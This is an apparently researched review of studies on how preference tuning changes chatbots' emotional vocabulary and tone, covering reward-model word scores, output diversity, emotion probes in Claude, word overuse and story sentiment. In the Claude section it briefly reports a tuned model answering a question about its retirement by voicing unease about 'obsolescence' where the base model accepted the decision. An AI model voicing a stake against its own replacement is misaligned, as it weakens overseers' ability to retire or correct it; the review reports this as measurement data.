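Researchers can inspect a reward model's scores directly if its developers have released it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten released models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

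One small reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity", and its top words also included "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". Another small reward model from the same developer put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "imagination" highly. Chatbots tuned with these two models would be pushed toward rather different vocabularies. The researchers found that reward models built on the same base model tended to agree, so the differences don't come only from the raters, and a reward model evidently keeps some word preferences from its pretraining.

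Christian and colleagues then matched the scores with word lists that rate sentiment, one of them on a scale from −5 to 5. As expected with such a question, more positive words scored higher. But in eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. The scores of positive words were also more spread out, so the reward models separated words like "good" and "wonderful" more sharply than words like "bad" and "dreadful".

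The more the scores differ, the more the formula concentrates the output on the highest scores. If a chatbot's replies consisted of such words, tuning would favour a few of the most positive words over those that are merely pleasant. Negative words would become rare as a group, but their proportions relative to one another would change less because their scores are close together.

When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed. Negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among them on average, although only five of the ten models showed this steeper slope individually. The reward models therefore give higher scores to words that fit the question, rather than simply giving negative words lower scores, and a chatbot tuned on those scores should still be able to call a bereavement heartbreaking. Its vocabulary would narrow if the same few fitting words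 scored highest each time.

The study offers a partial test of typicality bias. More frequent English words got higher scores in most of the models under all three prompts, which asked for the "greatest", "worst" and "best" thing. Since positive words are also more common, the researchers repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The link with frequency then remained significant in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". If this held for ordinary replies, tuning would favour common words most strongly on unpleasant subjects, where people most need to tell shame from anger. Some uncommon words also scored highly, however, including "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

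Reward models learn from full responses, so one-word answers are unusual for them to score, and "greatest" and "worst" call for extreme words that a consoling reply might never use. In a 200-word reply, the choice between "sad" and "bereft" may change the score much less than length, structure or accuracy does. In context, a negative word may also please raters, as in "You sound furious, and I would be too." The study therefore shows that scores can differ by emotional word, but not how often such differences decide which reply wins.

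### Diversity before and after tuning

The formula predicts that preference tuning will make answers more alike for some patterns of rater taste, and studies of diversity in general mostly find that it does. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, quotes three responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. All three are about a Dr. Amelia with an ailing or elderly relative. In one she watches "with a heavy heart", and in another her "heart sank".

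Kirk and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the training stages. They used the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 outputs from the instruction-trained model and 16 from the same model after RLHF. They measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF made answers to the same input substantially less diverse. On some measures it also made answers to different inputs more alike, though to a lesser extent. However, the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input. The comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning well, but it covers only one small model from 2023, and the outputs were mostly not about feelings.

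In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied word associations rather than word choice. They had models simulate 150 people, each of whom was asked twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. Asking twice separates disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. Human participants scored 15.82 on the resulting measure of diversity, and no model came near that. Preference-tuned models generally scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without that tuning, except for the Gemma models at some temperature settings. For abstract words such as "optimism", the models chose only a handful of colours, while people chose many.

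In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of the same thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 with animals and 0.69 with politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by 0.079 on average, which is small compared with the gap between most of the models and people. The comparison is also less controlled than Kirk and colleagues', because the two models in a pair shared a base model but not always the same instruction examples. All ten models had only 7 billion parameters.

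The best-known study of sameness in chatbot answers, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), covers more than 70 models. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

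These figures look less dramatic against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the original figure comes from answering the same question.

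Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the study's most famous example, metaphors for time. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a sample of human answers for comparison. Similarly, if a chatbot writes "heartbroken" in four out of five condolences, that is a loss of emotional range only if people would have varied their wording more.

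*Artificial Hivemind* does not show what causes the sameness either. It compares finished models with each other, not with their earlier versions, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or something else. Their human ratings are more useful here. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely among responses that people liked about equally. Part of that drop is automatic, since any correlation weakens when the ratings hardly differ. But if a reward model scores "gutted" and "crestfallen" differently where people are indifferent, training amplifies that difference just as it would a real preference, and the chatbot could lose words that its raters had nothing against.

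### Instruction data, chat format and temperature

Instruction data are the most serious rival explanation. In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, instruction training removed more variety than preference tuning did. But Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that models with instruction training alone don't become repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these claims. In its experiments, training on examples could make a model's answers less or more diverse, depending on the model and the dataset, and could bring their diversity closer to that of the target data whether it started above or below it.

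Instruction data can't account for the further loss that Kirk and colleagues measured, because both of their models had been through the same instruction training. The effects of instruction data and preference training are still hard to separate, because the example answers for their instruction-following model came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained on human preferences. Such examples can pass one group of raters' tastes on to a new model before anyone collects new preferences. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that diversity in the model's next-token predictions and diversity in its finished outputs responded differently to each training stage.

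The chat template is a narrower possible cause. It is the fixed set of markers that shows a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. During training, these markers appear with polite, organized answers, so the markers alone may come to trigger that style. *Verbalized Sampling* cites *The Price of Format* (2025) for the claim that rigid templates restrict creativity. This effect could explain part of the gap between a chatbot and a base model, which gets no template, but not a difference between two versions of a chatbot that receive the same template.

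Chatbots differ widely in their stylistic habits. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve chatbots. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and Meta's Llama chatbots used none, while a sample of published human essays averaged 3.23. The base model of Llama 3.1 8B did use a few (0.49 per 1,000 words), so later training had removed the habit. Freeburg attributes this to RLHF, though instruction training could equally be responsible. Either way, a developer's choices after pretraining can apparently suppress a stylistic habit altogether, and they might do the same to emotional phrases such as "I'm livid".

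Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, as typicality bias did in the table of four words when α equalled β, so someone who saw only the output couldn't tell which of the two had caused it.

Another common setting, top-p, can have an effect of the same size. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% and discards the rest. Of the four words before any tuning, it would keep "sad", "upset" and "gutted", whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.9, and "crestfallen" would never appear. The effective number of words would fall from 3.6 to 2.9 without any change in the model. A chatbot's apparent loss of vocabulary may therefore come partly from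 its settings, so a fair comparison has to use the same settings for both models. Kirk and colleagues did this by sampling all their models at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature restores few of the lost words, which suggests that sharpening isn't the only cause. A higher temperature also makes unlikely grammar and factual claims more common, so the text often becomes incoherent before it becomes interesting. Murthy and colleagues found that raising the temperature, to as high as 2, added less diversity than changing the context in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2, together with min-p, a method that discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one. Even so, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure proves little about other methods.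 They had more success with changing the prompt. When they told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

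## Experiments on emotional expression in tuned models

The diversity lost in Kirk and colleagues' models may have had little to do with words for feelings. Research on emotion itself takes two main forms. Some researchers compare how a base model and its tuned version represent or express emotion. Others ask a finished chatbot to express a strong emotion and measure how much of it appears in the text.

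### Claude before and after tuning

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot from their employer, Anthropic. They measured its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that feeling, and they forbade it to use the word or any direct synonym. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is a direction in the space of activations, or "emotion vector", which works as a probe. The closer the model's activations lie to the "sad" direction at some point in a text, the higher the "sad" score. (The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction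 and 0 for an unrelated one.)

The researchers then gave the same prompts to the base model and the finished chatbot. Some prompts were neutral questions and others were emotionally charged. One user had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot really listened, another called it basically perfect, and a third asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it. The researchers took each reading at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. These are the average scores for ten of the emotions:

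| Emotion | Base model | Finished chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
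| spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

After tuning, "sad" and "heartbroken" rose, while "happy" and "joyful" fell. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift toward lower valence and lower arousal, and suggest that training pushed the model away from both flattery and hostility.

The full list only partly fits that summary. "Calm" hardly changed, and "relaxed" didn't change at all. "Anxious" and "distressed", which are hardly calm states, rose, while "sleepy" and "indifferent" fell. Some pleasant emotions also rose, including "grateful" and "peaceful". The researchers' other description, that inward, restrained emotions rose and outwardly expressive ones fell, fits better. "Empathetic" scored highest in both the base model and the finished chatbot.

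The shifts in emotion were similar on neutral and charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 across the emotions, though they were somewhat larger on charged prompts. Replies to practical questions therefore shifted toward brooding much as replies to confessions of loneliness did. This is a change in average tone, which does not necessarily make replies more alike.

The contrast between emotions was greater in the finished chatbot than in the base model, which does not look like blunting. Across all 171 emotions, average scores ranged from −0.028 to 0.035 in the base model and from −0.044 to 0.050 in the chatbot.

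These numbers measure activations inside the model, not how often it uses particular words. In transcripts from the model's training, the "angry" vector was active during a refusal that began "I can't help with designing features intended to exploit children's brain development". An emotion lexicon would find no anger in that sentence, except perhaps in the word "exploit". Activations are somewhat related to wording, since the "sad" vector makes tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. But a higher "brooding" score doesn't mean that the chatbot writes "brooding" more often or uses a narrower range of emotional words.

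The few replies the researchers print suggest franker wording after tuning. When told it was perfect, the base model said it was "flattered", while the tuned chatbot said such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". When asked about retirement, the base model said it would "accept that decision", while the tuned chatbot said it found "something unsettling about obsolescence". These prompts had unusually large shifts in activation, so the replies aren't a fair sample of the chatbot's conversation.

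The researchers took emotion vectors from the finished chatbot and applied them to the base model, which assumes, as they state, that a vector means the same thing in both models. The base model already described itself as an AI assistant from Anthropic, so its output was not a pure sample of human writing. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot also can't show which stage of training produced the gloom.

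### Recognizing emotions and producing them

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a kitchen table is set for two. One plate is untouched, and a man's photograph and a small urn sit across from his wife's seat. A simple classifier then tried to identify each scene's emotion, out of eight, from the model's activations.

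Tuning made almost no difference to the classifier's scores. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.988 with the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.981 with the tuned version. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.989 and 0.987. The smallest model's score fell the most, from 0.954 to 0.933. Distinguishing emotional scenes from neutral ones was easier, with scores of 0.999 or 1.000 for all six versions. Keeman also tested 24 scenes that were just as vivid but unemotional. The classifier gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, so it was not merely detecting vivid description.

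Tuning rearranged the activations, but not consistently. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, texts clustered mainly by whether they contained emotional words. In the tuned version, they clustered by emotion. The change went the other way in Gemma. Keeman treats this part as exploratory because there were only a few scenes for each emotion and topic, and no other clinician had checked them.

These tests concern something like what Vine and colleagues call passive vocabulary. A model whose activations distinguish grief from rage could still respond to both with "That sounds really hard."

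In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) came closer to studying active vocabulary by also measuring activations while models wrote. Jeong extracted one set of vectors for 20 emotions while a model generated emotional stories and another while it read prepared passages. The table gives the average similarity between the vectors of different emotions. Lower numbers mean that the vectors are more distinct.

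| Model | Writing, base | Writing, tuned | Reading, base | Reading, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.601 |

The numbers for writing fell in the two Llama models, steeply in one and slightly in the other, and stayed the same in Mistral. They should have risen if tuning had merged neighbouring emotions. Jeong concludes that the effect of RLHF depends on the model family.

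The Llama result may have a more mundane explanation. Jeong points out that a base model can't reliably follow an instruction to write a sad story. If the base version of Llama 3.2 strayed from the prompts and produced similar text for "sad" and "hostile", the two vectors would resemble each other even if the model distinguished the emotions well. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction training.

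Other work on these representations is mixed. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B preserved the relations between emotions slightly less consistently than its base model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's analysis on an open base model but did not test a tuned version of the same model, so the differences between that model and Claude could come from tuning, the model family or the developer.

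Still, no study here found that tuning erases a model's distinctions between emotions. If a chatbot overuses "overwhelmed", the cause is more likely how it chooses words, since it can evidently tell the alternatives apart.

### Words that become more frequent

The most direct test of word choice concerns scientific English. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before ChatGPT, and cut each in half. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves, producing more than two million words from each model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned model, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more than the human authors had in the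 real second halves.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs, matched for length, in which one version had far more of the words the tuned model overuses. They recruited raters mostly from English-speaking African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 judgments. Raters preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

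A preference that small could matter. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the preference-tuning formula turns a 52.4 to 47.6 split into a sevenfold increase in the odds. But the two versions differed in several words, so each word's share of that effect would be smaller.

The preference is less certain than Juzek and Ward's main test suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce. The very large test statistic in that analysis compares the preference with 0%, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

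"Nuanced" had the largest relative increase of any word, but participants chose the version rich in favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers have learned to notice the word and dislike it. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), reports hints of a similar reaction to "delve". Raters who worked before these words became notorious may have liked them, but the experiment can't show that.

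Juzek and Ward attribute the overused words to human feedback partly by elimination, because they knew of no evidence that instruction training causes such overuse. But the two models they compared differ in both kinds of training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The study does show that developers' choices after pretraining can make particular words many times more frequent. The same method would work on letters of condolence or posts about a breakup, with a list of emotional words in place of "nuanced" and "underscore".

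### Asking for strong emotion

A chatbot's usual tone may only be a default, so some researchers ask for a particular emotion and check whether the model can express it. Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models this way in *Don't Get Too Excited*. Each model played a character, such as Ana, a 17-year-old Spanish woman, in one of 25 emotional states that combined five levels of valence with five of arousal. It then answered a neutral script, and a regressor scored its replies for valence and arousal.

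The models' replies generally had higher valence and lower arousal than the researchers had requested. The models varied widely in how well they followed the request. For Mistral, the correlation between requested and measured values was 0.78 for valence but only 0.17 for arousal. For Orca 2, the figures were 0.15 and −0.14. Adding examples of the target emotion to the prompt helped some models but not others.

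In a second experiment, the researchers paired each of the four best models with a copy of itself and had the two talk for 20 rounds in opposite moods. In one conversation, Alex is in a very unpleasant, very excited state and Marie is in a very pleasant, very excited one. The researchers supplied Alex's opening line, in which Alex predicts "another disaster". One turn later, Alex is laughing and calls the thrill of not knowing "exhilarating".

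When one speaker was happy and the other unhappy, and both were highly aroused, the average gap in valence between them shrank from 2.0 to 0.2 in Llama 3, from 2.0 to 0.4 in Llama 3.2 and from 2.2 to 0.2 in Gemma 2. In Mistral it shrank only from 1.9 to 1.4. But when Fazzi and colleagues paired an agitated, unhappy Mistral speaker with a calm, neutral one, the gap in arousal fell from 1.7 to 0.1.

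This is literal homogenization, because two speakers with different instructions end up in the same mood. Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The supplied greetings guaranteed some difference between the speakers before the model had written anything for them. Some pairs also ran out of things to say after about ten rounds and exchanged goodbyes until the end, and almost any two speakers would sound alike when saying goodbye. People also catch each other's moods, and the experiment has no human conversations for comparison.

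The apparent restraint may also come from the regressor, whose predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal. A regressor that predicts moderate values for extreme text would make any model look restrained. Fazzi and colleagues did not test base models, so the restraint could have come from any stage of training.

*AI with Emotions* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion on a similar task, finding that all the models it tested could express the requested states. It scored each reply by the angle between the requested and measured emotion on the map of valence and arousal, which does not measure intensity. A faintly pleasant reply to a request for bliss gets a perfect score if its valence and arousal are in the right proportion. The two studies can therefore both be right if the models express the requested kind of emotion but too weakly.

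### How much of the requested intensity arrives

Kim and Khalid put a number on the shortfall. They request a series of values of valence or arousal between −1 and +1 for the same prompt, measure each reply, and calculate the slope of the line that best fits the results:

> gain = average over prompts of [Σ (t − t̄)(â(t) − ā) / Σ (t − t̄)²]

Here t is the requested value, â(t) is the measured value of the reply, and t̄ and ā are their averages over the series. In the earlier example, requests for −1, 0 and +1 produce −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The numerator is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the gain is 0.2. A model that always produces the requested intensity has a gain of 1, and one whose replies don't change with the request has a gain of 0.

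The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to follow such requests. For each prompt and target, they sampled candidate replies from the model as it was before this training. A regressor scored the candidates, and DPO trained the model to favor those closer to the target over those further away. Even after this training, the gain was only 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Requests for the maximum valence of 1 produced replies with an average valence of about 0.19.

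Kim and Khalid trace the problem to the candidate pool. For the average prompt, even the most extreme candidate was only about 0.22 from neutral in valence and 0.13 in arousal. DPO can't learn to prefer a furious or ecstatic reply that was never sampled, as the formula for preference tuning also implies. To check whether the models had misread the request, the researchers replaced the written target with a learned numerical input, but the valence gain was no better, at 0.21 or less.

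If the pool is the bottleneck, a more extreme pool should raise the gain. The original targets had come from EmoBank's mostly neutral sentences, so the researchers first spread the targets evenly over the whole range. Then they also raised the sampling temperature to 1.2 and drew 16 candidates per prompt:

| Training | Valence gain | Arousal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, targets from EmoBank | 0.26 | 0.13 |
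| Llama, evenly spread targets | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama, evenly spread targets and a hotter, larger pool | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B, evenly spread targets and a hotter, larger pool | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Valence improved by about half but remained far below 1. On Llama, replies to moderate targets also became slightly less accurate. Arousal hardly changed on average and varied widely between training runs (0.14 ± 0.07, against ± 0.02 for valence). Even the hotter pool contained few highly aroused replies, with a typical extreme of only 0.15. The regressor also measures arousal less accurately than valence, so some of the variation between runs may be noise.

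The results fit the pool explanation without proving it. Kim and Khalid changed the targets, the temperature and the number of candidates, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much each change contributed. Changing only the targets accounted for half of the gain in valence on Llama, although evenly spread targets would themselves produce stronger candidates.

Without human readers, it is also unclear how noticeable a gain of 0.40 is. In response to a headline about a hopeful development in autism research, the original model wrote "a very encouraging development" and the improved model wrote "thrilled", which is plainly stronger. But in response to a prompt about finding outdated baby food in a shop, the original wrote "That's just disgusting to think about" and the improved model wrote "Ugh, that's disturbing." The regressor scored the improved model's reply as more unpleasant (−0.54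 against −0.37), perhaps because the original's reply was longer, but many readers would disagree.

More intense replies weren't more varied. Distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are distinct, fell slightly on Llama, from 0.570 to 0.538. A developer who made a chatbot's replies less bland might still find that it repeated the same emotional words, such as "thrilled".

The study does not show that preference tuning caused the undershoot. Kim and Khalid's "base model" is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through instruction training and Meta's own preference tuning. Its tendency to avoid extreme replies could come from either of these, or from pretraining on human text, which is mostly mild. All four models in the table had also been through the researchers' DPO training, so the table doesn't show whether that training raised or lowered the gain. Sampling candidates from the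 true base model would be a useful next step.

The pool explanation suggests how a small loss could grow. Developers often run several rounds of preference tuning, each on replies from the latest version of the model. If one round makes furious and ecstatic replies rare, raters in the next round will seldom get the chance to choose one, even if they would have liked it. Nobody has yet tested this for emotion.

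### Separating the stages of training

*The One-Word Census* (2026) studied short answers to prompts such as "Pick a word" using copies of models from each stage of training, which can show where a change begins. It measured, in bits, how far a model's answers were from those of 105 chatbots. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 at the base stage to 2.44 after instruction training. DPO then lowered it only to 2.18, and reinforcement learning to 2.15. In Tülu 3 8B, these later stages moved the answers slightly away from the other chatbots'.

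The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The word appeared after instruction training, even though it is rare in the training data for the later stages. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. A word that a chatbot overuses for a feeling could likewise come from instruction training and become less common after preference tuning.

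This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' results for two other versions of Olmo, and it weakens Juzek and Ward's argument by elimination. The result may not hold for all models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the stage responsible for narrowing varied with the training recipe and model size. It also proposes that a few stock tokens, such as an opening "Sure", are enough to confine a base model to a much narrower range of continuations. If this also applies to consoling replies, an opening like "I'm so sorry to hear that" might determine much of the emotional vocabulary before the chatbot addresses the user's problem.

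*Gemma Needs Help* provides the best evidence that preference tuning can itself change how models express emotion. It tested models by repeatedly rejecting their answers, often to puzzles with no solution, and used another model to score the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo showed similar levels of frustration, but later training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and Olmo. When the models continued a reply from a neutral opening, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the tuned Qwen and Olmo.

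The researchers then applied DPO to the tuned Gemma, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. In each pair, the preferred reply was calm and the rejected one frustrated. The share of replies that scored 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the effect extended to factual and opinion questions, which the training had not included. The model's score on a test of emotional understanding did not get worse.

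The starting model was the same, so the DPO training must have caused the difference. Training on 650 calm replies, with no rejected replies, did not reduce the frustration. This fits the idea that preference tuning is good at removing wording because it includes examples of what to avoid, though the two methods also differed in their data and settings.

But the researchers chose the calm replies for reliability and safety, and no rater had expressed a preference for them. The experiment shows that preferences can suppress an emotion quickly and broadly, but not that ordinary raters' preferences do so. The frustration score also doesn't show whether the model's emotional vocabulary shrank or just became milder.

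Together, these experiments leave little doubt that tuning changes emotional tone, but the direction depends on the developer. Claude became gloomier, Gemma more distressed and Qwen less distressed. The evidence that human preferences reduce the number of different emotional words is still indirect. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would compare one model before and after preference tuning on ordinary raters' choices, using the same emotional prompts and sampling settings, and count the effective number of emotional words in equal amounts of text.

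## How chatbot text differs from human text in emotion

In news, social media and fiction, models mostly write more neutrally or cheerfully than people do. When they play medical patients, they express more fear, disgust and sadness than human actors do. The clearest difference is in replies to people in distress, where most chatbot replies follow one pattern, unlike most human replies.

### News

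Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gathered 13,371 articles that *The New York Times* published after the release of the models they were testing. They gave each of six models a headline and the first three words of the article's opening paragraph, and had it write the rest, up to 200 tokens. A classifier then gave every paragraph one of seven labels. These are the percentages:

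| Label | Journalists | Average of the models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2 | 54.6 | 53.7–56.6 |
| Fear | 10.8 | 8.7 | 8.3–9.3 |
| Disgust | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.2–8.3 |
| Sadness | 8.5 | 9.4 | 8.8–9.7 |
| Joy | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.5–9.8 |
| Anger | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.1–7.7 |
| Surprise | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7–3.5 |

All six models wrote fewer fearful and disgusted paragraphs and more joyful ones than the journalists, but the average gaps were only about one or two percentage points. Sad paragraphs were also more common in the models' text, so the models weren't simply more cheerful. On average, the models covered as wide a range of emotions as the journalists. With neutral paragraphs excluded, the effective number of emotions was 5.7 out of a possible 6 for both the journalists and the average of the models.

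Preference tuning can't explain this tilt, because all six models were base models (four sizes of the original LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B). The researchers suspect the main cause was that developers removed toxic text from the training data. The sampling settings may have contributed, since a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 both favour likely wording. The models were also given only a headline, while the journalists knew what had happened. A model that isn't told how many people died in a fire may be less likely to write a frightening paragraph about it. If a chatbot's news writing has a tilt of this size, the tilt may well have existed before preference tuning.

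### Social media

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same classifier on 12,200 Twitter posts and 10,900 Reddit posts about climate change. They tested Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on two tasks. In one, each model received only the post and replied to it. In the other, the researchers told the model to assume it was the author and continue the passage.

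Gemma's continuations of Reddit posts kept the original emotion for 38% of fearful posts and 34% of angry posts, but only 13% of sad posts and 10% of joyful posts. When Gemma replied to posts instead, more than half of its replies were neutral for every emotion in the original posts. The other models also shifted toward neutral, Claude and Llama 3.3 more than Llama 3.

These figures probably exaggerate the models' restraint, because the researchers compared each reply with the original post rather than with human replies. A person who answers an angry stranger may be calm too. Classifier errors also create some apparent loss of emotion. If the classifier mistakes a calm post for an angry one, a calm continuation will seem to have lost anger.

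Xu and colleagues also report that the models' emotions were less intense, especially anger, fear, disgust and joy. The evidence for this finding is much weaker because they used the classifier's probability for each emotion as its intensity. A probability of anger indicates how clearly a text is angry, not how angry it is. For example, "I'm a little annoyed" clearly expresses anger, but only mild anger.

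Their results table also contains an error. It compares the models' text with the original posts for seven emotions, but the seven Twitter rows are the same as the seven Reddit rows under different emotions. At least one set must therefore be mislabeled. They add to the confusion by stating in the discussion that anger and fear increased in most cases. Gemma did reply angrily to 21% of the disgusted Reddit posts. The shift toward neutral replies comes from separate figures and is more reliable than the claim about intensity.

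### Fiction

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes generated stories as clustering, compared with human stories, at high valence and low arousal (positive, calm emotion). *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that generated stories also lacked variety in their arcs, the patterns of rising and falling fortune. The stories became more varied when the researchers specified an arc in the prompt, so the sameness was partly a default.

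In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) measured cheerfulness through the relationships between characters. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write about 250 science-fiction stories each, and divided every story into roughly 100 passages. A classifier marked each passage as positive or negative, and the relationship between two characters counted as positive (+1) or negative (−1) depending on the passages in which both appeared. Between 62% and 83% of the relationships in the models' stories were positive, compared with 47% in 168 human stories (average scores of 0.24 to 0.66 for the models and −0.06 for the human stories).

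The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old books. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between old and modern science fiction, and some may come from the prompts, which all used the same template. The shared template could also explain why the models' scores varied less from story to story than the human scores did. Nonaka and Perry's measure also reflects the mood of the scenes that characters share, so two devoted friends in a disaster would count as having a negative relationship.

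Chatbot stories can stay cheerful even when the prompt asks for a sad one. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), a study of stories for computer games, asked for plots in which fortunes steadily fall. The measured valence stayed fairly flat or fluctuated around a moderately positive level. The researchers acknowledge that their emotion classifier might be biased toward positive labels, so the stories could have been darker than their scores.

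Models also tend to give stories neat endings. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), GPT-4o mini's stories had no character development and ended with the village becoming a beacon of hope and sustainability. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human stories with those in stories by models from four families. Most of the human stories left something about a character unresolved, while the models more often gave characters a definite conclusion. Neat endings seldom leave a reader both hopeful and uneasy, as open endings can.

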